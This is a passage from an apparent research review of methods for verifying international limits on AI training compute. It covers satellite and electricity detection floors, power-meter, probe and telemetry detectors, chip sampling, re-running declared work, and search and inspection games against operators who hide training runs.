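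Koopmanschap and Barten consider two other methods and find neither suitable for a wide search. Intercepting network traffic reveals little because the traffic that distinguishes a training run passes between chips inside the site. Seismic and acoustic sensors must be near a building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### How a floor limits the value of coverage

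Repeated satellite passes can make up for a weak signal only if each pass has some chance of revealing a small site. Extra passes don't help if the site looks just like a hotel.

Clymer's results leave both possibilities open, because a classifier with a 10% hit rate would miss all four small sites about two times in three. The evidence from cooling equipment makes it more likely that the chance of detection drops steeply near the floor. If it does, once a verifier has clear pictures of the whole country, further passes would mainly help to spot new construction sooner and see places that clouds had covered.

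Combining satellites with electricity data helps most above the detection floor. A cold store or paper mill might have a suspiciously steady load, but the cold store might have an unremarkable roof and the paper mill might look nothing like a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent for this reason. But both signals come from the power that a site uses, so both weaken as the site gets smaller. A 0.1 MW data centre has ordinary air conditioning and an ordinary electricity bill, so it is likely to escape both checks.

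The usefulness of these methods depends on the compute threshold in an agreement. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a site larger than every estimate of the smallest detectable size, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP fits in a site smaller than all of them. Detection is most uncertain for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs a site of 10 to 15 MW. Clymer's classifier might recognise such a site, but the sites that Scher and Thiergart expect a search to find are much larger.

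As chips improve, training runs of a given size will become harder for satellites to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years, but the cooling equipment that makes a 10 MW site recognisable would still appear only on sites of about that power. Even if satellites could enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when a treaty began, they might not be able to a few years later.

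All of these estimates become less reliable if the operator is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undiscovered if it were deliberately concealed.

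## What inspection of a known data centre can find

A verifier looking for a hidden run in a known data centre already has the address and, if the agreement allows it, can install equipment there. The size of the building therefore matters much less than it does for satellite monitoring.

Inspection methods differ in how much they reveal and what they require. One meter on the main power supply covers the whole building. A probe on the cables that feed a chip gives far more detail about that chip but none about its neighbours. The chips' own counters (telemetry) need no new hardware, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Inspectors can go further and examine the logs of randomly chosen chips. The deepest check is to re-run some of the declared work.

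### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats a step many thousands of times. In each step the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results and wait for one another at lower power. In large clusters a step takes about a second. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of that time, and their power use falls by about 30% during the exchange. Since power use rises and falls at the same time in all the chips in a run, the swing should appear on a meter at the building's power supply.

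Running a finished model for users (inference) has no such shared rhythm. The software adds and removes requests at every step, which spreads the power fluctuations over many frequencies.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector for this rhythm. Operators keep power recordings from large data centres private, so the tests use simulated data. In the simulation, one main job uses 90% of the site's power and a few small training jobs use the rest. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of power readings.

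A training run's rhythm drifts in practice because every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. This drift makes the run harder to detect with a simple test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detects 98% of training runs when the rhythm is steady, 59% when it typically strays by 0.1 cycles per second (Hz), and 23% when it strays by 0.4 Hz.

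The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it moves, using a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works in three steps:

1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measure how much the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. For each frame j and frequency k, calculate L(k, j), the logarithm of the fluctuation at that frequency divided by the typical fluctuation in the frame.
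3. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.

The score of the best path is:

V = (1/N) × max [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

N is the number of frames. The first sum is higher when the path stays on strong fluctuations, and the second is a penalty of one unit for each step up or down in frequency. A drifting training rhythm scores high because the path can change frequency gradually to follow it. Inference scores low because its strongest fluctuations jump between frequencies, so the penalties for following them would exceed the gain.

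With the threshold set so that 1% of recordings without a training run raise an alarm, the detector finds every training run when the drift is 0.4 Hz or less. It finds 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%. The verifier would have to install its own meter, because ordinary billing meters typically record use only every 15 to 60 minutes. The meter's position also matters, because grid operators already want data centres to smooth out these swings, and a meter upstream of smoothing equipment would record smaller swings than one nearer the chips.

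The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these results. The researchers built the inference half of the simulation themselves, and nobody has yet checked it against recordings from a real site. The detector also responds to any persistent beat. Servers that only process long prompts may produce one, and so may bulk testing of finished models. The power controller on a single Nvidia A100 chip produces one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. A verifier could keep a list of the beats that could cause false alarms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to compile it.

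### A day of evidence

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent site would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. The verifier can do much better by combining the windows.

The test gives each window a weight of 1/(2√p), where p is the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. It multiplies these weights as the day goes on. A score that only 1% of innocent windows reach gives a weight of 5, and a median score gives a weight of 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row at the 1% level, or 25 minutes.

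The weights of innocent windows average 1, so their product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent site's product passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Three of 2,000 simulated innocent days raised an alarm. A real site could produce false alarms more often, because an unusual background load might last for weeks and affect every window in the same way.

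In the hardest case tested, an operator who tried to hide the rhythm of training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, and 13% of runs escaped a full day of monitoring. With 10,000 H100s, a run that would have taken 29 days would take eight weeks. The 93% figure comes from a very small model of 30 million parameters trained on a single chip, so the extra computation needed to hide a large run could be quite different.

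Watching for longer would not catch most of the runs that escaped detection. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up at all, and permanent blind spots like this make repeated checks less useful than they seem.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

A verifier who detects a rhythm can identify the kind of work going on, but checking compliance with a compute threshold also requires knowing how much computation was done. Although every operation uses energy, total energy use may not be enough to determine that amount.

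Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw constrains covert compute only weakly, because the energy per operation depends on things that an outside meter cannot measure. On an A100, the number format changes the energy per operation by a factor of up to 13.5, because 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. The values of the numbers change it by a factor of 1.9. The chip's voltage probably changes it by another factor of 1.5, but the researchers could not control the voltage, so they based this figure on chip physics.

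They define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do if it ran at full speed on its declared work. Two limits apply, and β is the smaller:

β = min [(h(r₂ − r₁) + u)/r₀, γ(1 − h)]

The first limit is energy. h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy that each declared operation could plausibly take. The verifier cannot tell what the difference between them was used for. The term u adds the uncertainty about power used for things other than computing, and r₀ is the least energy a hidden operation could take. The second limit is time, since hidden work has to fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free. The factor γ allows for hidden work in a faster number format, so β can exceed 1.

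For declared 16-bit work, the measured values are r₁ = 1.10, r₂ = 2.19 and r₀ = 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while u/r₀ is 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case is a machine that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity.

This worst case may be impossible to reach, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once. But an experiment on real chips reached 0.41, so the true figure for the A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The table shows how further access and assumptions reduce the bound. Each row includes the access and assumptions in the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to a site with 100,000 H100s at peak speed. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips.

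| What the verifier has | β | Hidden computation not ruled out in 29 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.9×10²⁶ |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.5×10²⁵ |
| Hidden work assumed to use as much energy per operation as part of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8×10²⁵ |
| Chips assumed to be active throughout | 0.059 | 1.5×10²⁵ |

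Even the lowest bound would allow a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at such a site. That bound would also be hard to achieve, because no deployed method lets a verifier confirm a chip's clock speed. Without that confirmation, re-running the declared work only brings β down to about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is doing, which a cautious verifier might not accept.

The two papers by the same team therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A power meter could provide good evidence of training at a site where the operator has declared none. But at a site that is allowed to train small models, the meter would register a training rhythm from runs above or below the threshold, and the verifier would have little idea which kind it was.

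### Probes and counters on individual chips

Measurements closer to the chip carry more information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

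Much of the evidence comes from the moment when training updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip then spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, and its power draw drops briefly. Most of the useful signal is below 20 kHz, so a much slower and presumably cheaper probe would work nearly as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. With an extra rule aimed at the brief drop in power, the detector caught at least 98% of the recordings of each kind of disguise, even kinds it had not been trained on. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. However, all the recordings came from a single chip, and the probe must be attached to the chip's cables. A site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, or a smaller number on chips chosen at random.

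Counters built into the chips avoid that expense. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of them, which report readings such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed once a second. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.1% false-alarm rate, and it worked about as well on chip models it had not been trained on.

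Over five rounds, they then tried to evade their own classifier and retrained it on the disguises that had worked. When the most difficult disguises were not in its training data, its accuracy on them was between 43% and 87%. Runs spread over several chips were much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging for verifiers, because every run large enough to matter uses many chips.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is high for a single chip but less of a problem across a building. If the errors fell at random, about 310 chips at a site with 10,000 chips and no training runs would look as if they were training at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 of them would raise the number to more than 1,200. But chips at one site often run the same program, so if the classifier misclassifies that program on one chip, it may do so on thousands.

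The more serious weakness is that an operator who controls the software can report whatever readings it likes. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. Commercial chips already have some security features of this kind, which cloud companies use to keep customers' data apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these features as well short of what a treaty would need, since a state could attack chips in its own buildings, but it also describes the gap as narrowing.

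These classifiers learn from examples of training. A verifier could instead record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this with a probe on one H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained forbidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

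The monitor depends heavily on the recordings. In one trial, the main recording left out the chip's idle periods, but the data used to set the alarm threshold included them. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, and nothing in its output revealed the fault. Testing the monitor on known training did expose the problem, because the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of those windows while the working one flagged all of them. A verifier would need to test its equipment this way regularly.

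### Sampling chips

Inspectors who can read a chip's history do not have to be watching during training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed such a scheme. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would read the logs of randomly chosen chips, and the operator would have to match each snapshot to a record of a permitted training run.

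Suppose a forbidden run used a fraction f of the operator's chips. One random check misses it with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one of n checks finds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks would catch the run 95% of the time. The formula does not depend on the total number of chips, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for 50,000, provided the run used 1% of them. The table applies this to an operator with a million H100s and a 29-day run.

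| Size of run (FLOP) | Share of the chips used | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

As with wide-area searches, lowering the size threshold tenfold takes about ten times the effort. But a few thousand checks is manageable, and the method works however small the training run is.

Shavit's own estimates assume that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run and considers a 30-day period. They also assume that each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average and that a run can spread over any number of chips without losing efficiency.

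The snapshot rate matters little for a long run. If snapshots come at random times, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of storing at least one. A chip that trains for three days has only a 26% chance, but finishing the run in three days would take ten times as many chips. A randomly chosen chip would then be 2.7 times as likely to hold evidence, so a faster run would not help the operator avoid detection.

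The scheme needs a log that the operator cannot alter and a complete list of chips to sample from, because a chip missing from the list cannot be sampled.

### Re-running declared work

An operator could give an inspector false records, so the verifier needs to check the records too. It can take a saved copy of the model from partway through a declared run, repeat the next stretch of training on its own chips, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The same sampling formula applies. If 1% of the stretches in a record were false, re-running 300 chosen at random would expose at least one false stretch 95% of the time.

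The comparison is difficult because chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the verifier can reproduce an inference result exactly if the operator records details such as the model of chip, the exact version of the AI model and which requests the chip processed together. Instead of every intermediate number, the operator can store a short code calculated from the numbers near the end of the computation. These numbers depend on all the earlier steps, so any change would almost certainly alter the code.

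Methods for verifying training are less settled. Baker and colleagues expect a verifier to reproduce training results only approximately, and warn that an operator might invent results that pass this comparison without doing the training. The verifier needs further tests to catch this. It also needs its own cluster that both sides trust, where the operator can be sure that nobody copies its models.

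Re-running also leaves a large gap, because it can confirm that the declared work happened but not that nothing else did. Baker and colleagues would fill this gap by comparing the total computation that the chips appear to have done with the total that the declared work needed. Power readings are one way to estimate the first total, but the range of values for β shows how imprecise that estimate still is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, which records a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster as raw evidence for the same comparison.

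### Combining methods at one site

Since each method has a different weakness, Baker and colleagues propose using several together, and describe six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, another taps on the network cables between chips, and a third sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people.

Features in the chips could give the most exact account of what a chip has done, but they are the hardest to trust. If four million H100s turned out to have a flaw, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. Outside sensors are easier to secure and to fit to existing chips, but they have larger errors. Keeping those errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Network taps that covered all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign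 some of their hardware.

Baker and colleagues intend each layer to verify compliance by itself, so that an operator would have to defeat all of them. This is a research goal, not a description of existing equipment. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### A wide check that is also sensitive

Choosing between wide monitoring and deep inspection is easier when looking for hidden runs than when looking for hidden sites, because power meters are cheap enough to install at every known site and, if the simulations are right, detect most training there.

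The upper end of the 2023 estimate is 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If all of them declared that they did no training, one hid a run, and inspectors could visit 20, random visits with a 95% hit rate would find the run 1.4% of the time. Meters at every site, with an 87% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would flag one or two innocent sites on average. Inspectors could then visit every flagged site, and would find the run 83% of the time. The 87% comes from the hardest case in the simulations, so most attempts to hide a run would be detected more often.

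Rhythms at innocent sites could make the false-alarm rate much higher. At 5%, the meters would flag 66 innocent sites, more than the inspectors could visit, and the chance of success would fall to 25%. That is still 17 times the chance from choosing sites at random. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth would require real recordings from many data centres.

The comparison is less favourable where operators are allowed to train models below a threshold. Meters would flag many sites that were following the rules, and the verifier would have to sample chips or re-run declared work at each one to find out how large its runs were. The verifier would again have to choose between breadth and depth, though it would at least know where all the candidate sites are.

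## Searching for someone who hides in response

Koopman's solution assumes that a hidden site has a fixed location that the verifier is unsure of. An operator who wanted to avoid detection would study the verifier's methods before choosing a location. Koopman's solution can fail badly against such an operator because, when search effort is limited, it neglects the places that are hard to search, which are the ones the operator would prefer.

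A search game is a search problem in which the target chooses where to hide, knowing how the searcher behaves. In most versions, one side loses whatever the other gains.

### Equalising the places

Suppose again that a verifier divides X units of effort among several places. Effort xᵢ finds a site in place i with probability 1 − exp(−aᵢxᵢ), so a higher aᵢ means an easier place to search. An operator who knows the plan picks the place where this probability is lowest, so the verifier should make the lowest probability as high as possible. If one place had a lower probability than the rest, moving some effort there would raise the minimum. At the best division, then, aᵢxᵢ has the same value, c, everywhere:

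xᵢ = c/aᵢ

The efforts have to add up to X, so c = X/Σ(1/aᵢ), and the chance of finding the site is the same wherever it is:

P = 1 − exp(−X/Σ(1/aᵢ))

The operator's matching strategy is to pick place i at random with probability proportional to 1/aᵢ. The first unit of effort then adds the same chance of detection in every place, and no division of effort can give the verifier a better chance than P. Because the verifier can guarantee a chance of at least P and the operator can keep it from exceeding P, game theorists call P the value of the game.

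In this example, a searcher has two units of effort to divide between two places, an easy one with a = 1 and a hard one with a = 0.25. The table compares the game solution with an even split and with the plan that is best if the site is equally likely to be in either place.

| Plan | Effort in easy and hard place | Chance if the site is in the easy place | Chance if it is in the hard place | Average of the two |
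|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a 50/50 prior | 1.51 and 0.49 | 78% | 12% | 45% |
| Even split | 1 and 1 | 63% | 22% | 43% |
| Game solution | 0.4 and 1.6 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the operator picks a place by tossing a coin, the first plan finds the site 45% of the time. If the operator knows the plan and picks the place that is harder to search, the plan finds the site only 12% of the time. The game solution guarantees a 33% chance of finding it in either case. An even split gives the same guarantee only when all places are equally easy to search.

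The game solution puts 80% of the effort where each unit achieves the least, whereas astronomers surveying the sky point a telescope where each minute reveals the most sources. In exchange for its guarantee, the verifier accepts a chance of finding the run that is 12 percentage points lower if the operator turns out to have chosen at random. The game solution is the better of the two plans if the verifier thinks there is more than about a 35% chance that the operator knows the plan and will exploit it.

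The hardest place is also where improvements help most. Doubling a in the easy place raises the guarantee from 33% to 36%, but doubling a in the hard place raises the guarantee to 49%. If the operator gains access to a third place with a = 0.01, the verifier has to put 95% of its effort there and the guarantee falls to 2%. If a is zero anywhere, as it is for satellites looking for sites below their detection floor, the guarantee is zero.

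The formula assumes that the operator cares only about detection. But a place that is hard to search may also lack a good electricity supply or be expensive to build in. The verifier can then accept a lower chance of detection there than elsewhere, because the operator has other reasons to avoid it.

### Why the order has to be unpredictable

A verifier can divide satellite time finely, but inspections come in whole visits, so it has to spread them by choosing at random where to inspect.

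Hohzaki describes a simple game of this kind, in which a searcher looks in one place and receives a reward αᵢ for finding the hider in place i. Both players should choose each place with a probability proportional to 1/αᵢ, and the searcher's average reward is then 1/Σ(1/αᵢ). For inspections, the reward can be the probability of recognising a violation at the site where it occurs. Suppose the verifier can visit only one of two suspected sites, and inspectors would recognise a violation 90% of the time at one and 30% at the other. They should visit the harder site with 75% probability, which gives a 22.5% chance of success wherever the violation is. If they always went to the easier site, the operator would use the other one and never be caught.

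Random choice also matters when the verifier will eventually visit every site. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) covers games in which a searcher opens boxes one at a time to find a target as soon as possible. Suppose there are 100 buildings, each inspection takes a day and inspectors never miss. An operator who knows the order can use the last building and avoid detection until day 100. If the order is random, inspectors find the training run in 50.5 days on average. Lidbetter shows that they can achieve this by arranging the buildings in a circle and going round from a random starting point.

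With n equal places and a hit rate of q, the average number of inspections is:

n/q − (n − 1)/2

At a hit rate of 50%, the 100 buildings take 150.5 days.

The operator may also be able to move the chips. *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, 2020) cites a 1962 result for a hider who can choose a new place after every failed search. The search then takes n/q days on average, where n is the number of buildings and q is the hit rate, the chance that inspectors find the chips when they search the right building. For 100 buildings, moving lengthens the average search from 50.5 to 100 days if inspectors never miss, but only from 450.5 to 500 days if the hit rate is 20%. Inspectors with a weak method have to return to the same buildings anyway, so the operator gains little by moving. Moving is therefore mainly a defence against thorough inspection, and it is practical only for sites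 small enough to pack up.

When hit rates differ between places, a natural strategy for the hider is to choose each place with a probability proportional to its search time divided by its hit rate, which makes every place equally attractive to the searcher at the start. Lidbetter shows that this isn't always the hider's best strategy. In one example, two places take the same time to search, but the hit rate is 50% in one and 94% in the other. Under this strategy, the hider chooses the harder place 65% of the time. The searcher's best replies take an average of 2.5 to 3.1 searches to find a target in the harder place and 1.3 to 2.3 to find one in the easier place, so the hider should use the harder place even more often.

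Mathematicians have studied this game since the 1960s but have found few exact solutions, according to *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023). A verifier could not expect to calculate a perfect plan for thousands of real buildings, but it could still follow the general advice to return more often to places where its methods work poorly.

Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, solve a version closer to an inspectorate's work. A criminal organisation hides many items in warehouses of different sizes, and a police force sends several teams to search them, with a detection rate that depends on the warehouse. Under the optimal plan, the police draw each day's schedule at random from a list in which each schedule has a set probability. The list grows only in proportion to the number of warehouses,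 so the method is practical for large numbers of sites.

### Mixing fast and slow searches

In these games the searcher has only one method. *Optimal trade-off between speed and acuity when searching for a small object* (Alpern and Lidbetter, 2015) models a searcher who can choose between a fast speed and a slow one. Its main example is a search for landmines, where a team can drive quickly along a road but can detect a mine only by going slowly.

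Suppose it takes one hour to drive the road and four hours to search it. A team that always searches on the way out takes four hours to find a mine at the far end, and a team that always drives out first and searches on the way back takes five hours to find a mine near the start. A team that tosses a coin to choose between the two plans takes 2.5 hours on average wherever the mine is, because the plans take 4x and 5 − 4x hours to find a mine a fraction x of the way along.

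The hider's best strategy is also random. The probability of hiding within the first fraction x of the road is 1 − (1 − x)^γ, where γ is the difference between the slow and fast times divided by their sum. Here γ is 0.6, so the hider may choose any part of the road but chooses the last third slightly more than half the time.

Alpern and Lidbetter then give the team some chance of noticing the mine at full speed. The best plan changes as that chance rises:

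| Chance of detection at high speed | Best plan | Average time to find the mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Slow out or fast out, with equal probability | 2.5 hours |
| 30% | Slow out 38% of the time, fast out 62% | 2.2 hours |
| 50% | Always fast out, then slow on about one return trip in seven | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | Always fast out and slow back | 1 hour |

In the third row, the team drives back and forth at full speed and occasionally makes a slow return trip that the hider can't predict. In the last row, the team no longer needs to vary its plan because the chance of detection at full speed has reached 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the slow speed divided by the full speed.

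The same formulas apply to the earlier example, in which a wide-area check has a 60% hit rate and an inspection takes 50 times as long. If a fast pass takes one hour, about one return trip in 55 is slow under the best plan, which finds the target in 1.4 hours on average. A team that could detect nothing at high speed would need 25.5 hours. Fast checks can therefore save a lot of time even against a hider who knows the plan.

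However, this result depends on each fast pass having an independent chance of success. If the operator has found a permanent blind spot, only the rare slow trips can succeed. The same plan then takes between 109 and 159 hours, at least four times as long as choosing between the two basic plans by coin toss. An operator who can choose a location will look for this kind of blind spot.

Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018), in *Fast or Slow*, study separate places instead of a road. Each place has a fast search that takes time t_f and has a hit rate of q_f, and a slow one that takes t_s and has a hit rate of q_s. The target doesn't react, and the searcher knows the probability that it is in each place. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the searcher never needs the fast method in a place where:

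q_s/t_s ≥ q_f/t_f

The searcher never needs the slow method in a place where:

q_f(1 − q_s)/t_f ≥ q_s/t_s

The first condition is that the slow method finds at least as much per hour as the fast method. The second is that the fast method offers at least as much per hour after a slow search has failed as the slow search offered beforehand. This is stricter than reversing the first condition, because a slow search has the extra advantage of packing a lot of detection into one visit.

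If an inspection has a 95% hit rate and takes as long as 50 wide-area checks, the searcher should use only inspections when a check's hit rate is below 1.9%, and only checks when it is above 38%. Between these figures, the best method for a place depends on how likely the target is to be there and on what the searcher could do elsewhere. These cut-offs apply only if misses are independent and there are no false alarms, so in practice inspectors would still need to confirm what a check flags.

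A searcher has no reason to randomise when the target doesn't react. Clarkson's thesis also considers a target that can choose where to hide. The two conditions still hold, because they depend only on hit rates and search times. The game had not been studied for cases between the two conditions, but Clarkson expects that the best method in a given place would probably stay the same throughout the search. An intelligent hider makes all places about equally attractive to the searcher, and the searcher's best reply keeps them that way.

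If Clarkson is right, a verifier could tell operators which method it uses at each kind of site, as long as they could not predict which sites it would check next. In Alpern and Lidbetter's road example, the choice of speed has to be unpredictable because it determines when the searcher slowly searches each stretch.

### Splitting a run into parts

An operator may also divide a run among several sites. If the verifier finds each of k parts with probability d, and the finds are independent, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. Suppose it would find a single large site 95% of the time. Splitting that site lowers the chance of discovery only if:

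d < 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Splitting into two parts helps the operator only if the verifier finds each part less than 78% of the time. The threshold falls to 26% for ten parts and 3% for a hundred.

In the random-search formula, a 95% chance of detection requires an ax of 3.0. Ten parts give the same overall chance if ax is 0.30 for each, so an operator gains nothing from splitting if a site with a tenth of the power has a tenth of the ax. Splitting helps the operator when small sites are disproportionately hard to detect, as they are when there is a detection floor. If the verifier had only a 2% chance of finding each of the ten parts, its chance of finding at least one would be 18%.

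Finding one site may not stop a run that is spread across several. Hohzaki's survey covers "accumulation games", in which a hider conceals several treasures and wins unless the searcher collects a certain number of them. Suppose a run needs eight of its ten sites and the verifier has a 10% chance of finding each one. The verifier then has a 65% chance of finding at least one site, but only a 7% chance of finding the three it needs to stop the run.

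These figures assume that the sites are unconnected. But sites working on one model have to exchange data, and they may share suppliers, staff or accounts. If finding any one site led inspectors to all the others, the chance of stopping the run would rise from 7% to 65%. Traffic between the sites could also reveal them to a verifier who had found none. On the other hand, ten sites with the same disguise might all escape detection. If the disguise had a 10% chance of failing, and failed either at every site or at none, the chance of finding any site would be only 10%.

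Progress in decentralised training, which lets distant sites train one model together, makes it easier to spread out a training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state secretly breaking an agreement would probably use highly distributed training for this reason, and that a verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

### When a violation stops paying

A verifier doesn't have to find every violation if the risk of discovery deters operators. Inspection games add the option for the inspected party to comply. Hohzaki traces these games to Dresher's 1962 analysis of inspections under arms-reduction treaties.

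In Dresher's game, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to use over a number of periods, and the operator can violate the treaty at most once. An undetected violation is worth 1 to the operator and a detected one is worth -1. If there are two periods and one visit, and the inspector picks the period by tossing a coin, the operator can wait to see whether the visit comes in the first period. Half the time it does, and the operator can safely violate in the second. Otherwise the visit is still to come, and the operator complies. This strategy is worth 0.5 on average.

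The inspector does better by using the visit in the first period only a third of the time, which reduces the operator's average gain to 0.33. The unused visit is a threat, and it disappears once the inspector has used it. With m visits over n periods, the operator's average gain under best play is:

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. The operator's gain is 0.85 with one visit in twelve months, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. A treaty that allows a fixed number of inspections a year would therefore encourage inspectors to keep some in reserve.

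Real gains and penalties are unlikely to be equal. Let G be what the operator gains from an undetected violation, L what it loses if caught, and d the probability of detection. A violation is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average, so it stops paying when:

d > G/(G + L)

An operator who can choose the place will compare this figure with the lowest d available, so the equalising solution gives the most deterrence for a given effort. In the example with two places, suppose the operator knows the search plan. The plan based on a 50/50 prior then deters them only if the penalty is at least 7.7 times the gain, while the equalising solution needs a penalty of only about twice the gain.

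Combining the two formulas gives the total effort needed to deter a violation in every place:

X > Σ(1/aᵢ) × ln(1 + G/L)

The table applies this to the same two places, where Σ(1/aᵢ) is 5.

| Penalty compared with gain | Detection probability needed | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3.5 units |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.4 units |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.5 units |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.05 units |

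A heavy penalty can thus replace a lot of searching, but punishing innocent operators weakens its effect. If an operator who complies still has a probability f of being penalized, the detection probability has to exceed (G + fL)/(G + L), where G is the gain from violating the rules and L is the penalty. With a penalty of nine times the gain, a 10% risk of false conviction raises the required detection probability from 10% to 19%.

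Late detection weakens deterrence too. If the verifier finds the run only after the operator has finished training and copied the model, the operator pays the penalty but keeps the gain. Deterrence then requires d > G/L. With a penalty of twice the gain, the chance of detection must exceed 50% instead of 33%. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection does not deter.

### How far deterrence can be trusted

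The verifier doesn't know G or L. A government might believe that a secret run would give it a lasting military advantage, and it might doubt that other states would agree on a serious punishment. If the gain is 20 times the penalty, the verifier needs a detection probability above 95%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, it needs only 10%. Nobody can measure which case is closer to the truth, so an error in estimating the gain could matter more than a large improvement in satellites or meters.

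Operators may also badly misjudge the chance of detection, and deterrence depends on what they believe it to be. An operator who puts the risk at 5% will go ahead unless the penalty is at least 19 times the gain, even if the true risk is 33%. The guarantee in the search game holds whatever the operator believes, because the chance of detection is the same everywhere. However, the guarantee is only that the verifier will catch a third of violators, not that anyone will be deterred.

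Deterrence therefore requires operators to know something about the search. A verifier using the equalising solution can publish how it divides its effort without lowering its guarantee. If it relies on inspections, it can publish the probability of visiting each site, as long as it keeps the result of each draw secret. However, a leak of the plan based on a 50/50 prior would cut that plan's chance of success from 45% to 12%.

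A public commitment can also keep the verifier from cutting back on inspections. If every operator complied, inspections would seem a waste of money and the verifier would be tempted to stop them, which would make violations worthwhile again. Suppose a visit always detects a violation and costs the verifier c, while an undetected violation does it harm D. Without a commitment, the operator violates with probability c/D in equilibrium, because at any lower rate a visit would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. If D is 100 times c, the operator violates 1% of the time. If a binding rule makes the verifier inspect with probability slightly above G/(G + L), the operator does better by complying.

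The case for keeping the detection rates, aᵢ, secret is stronger. An operator who doesn't know which places are hard to search can't deliberately choose them, and may do no better than picking at random. But a verifier that wants operators to believe in a high chance of detection may have to show them what its methods can do, which would also reveal where those methods are weak. In the example with two places, secrecy allows the verifier to catch 45% of operators who choose at random. Disclosure lowers the figure to 33%, but could still deter more violations if operators would otherwise underestimate the 45% risk.

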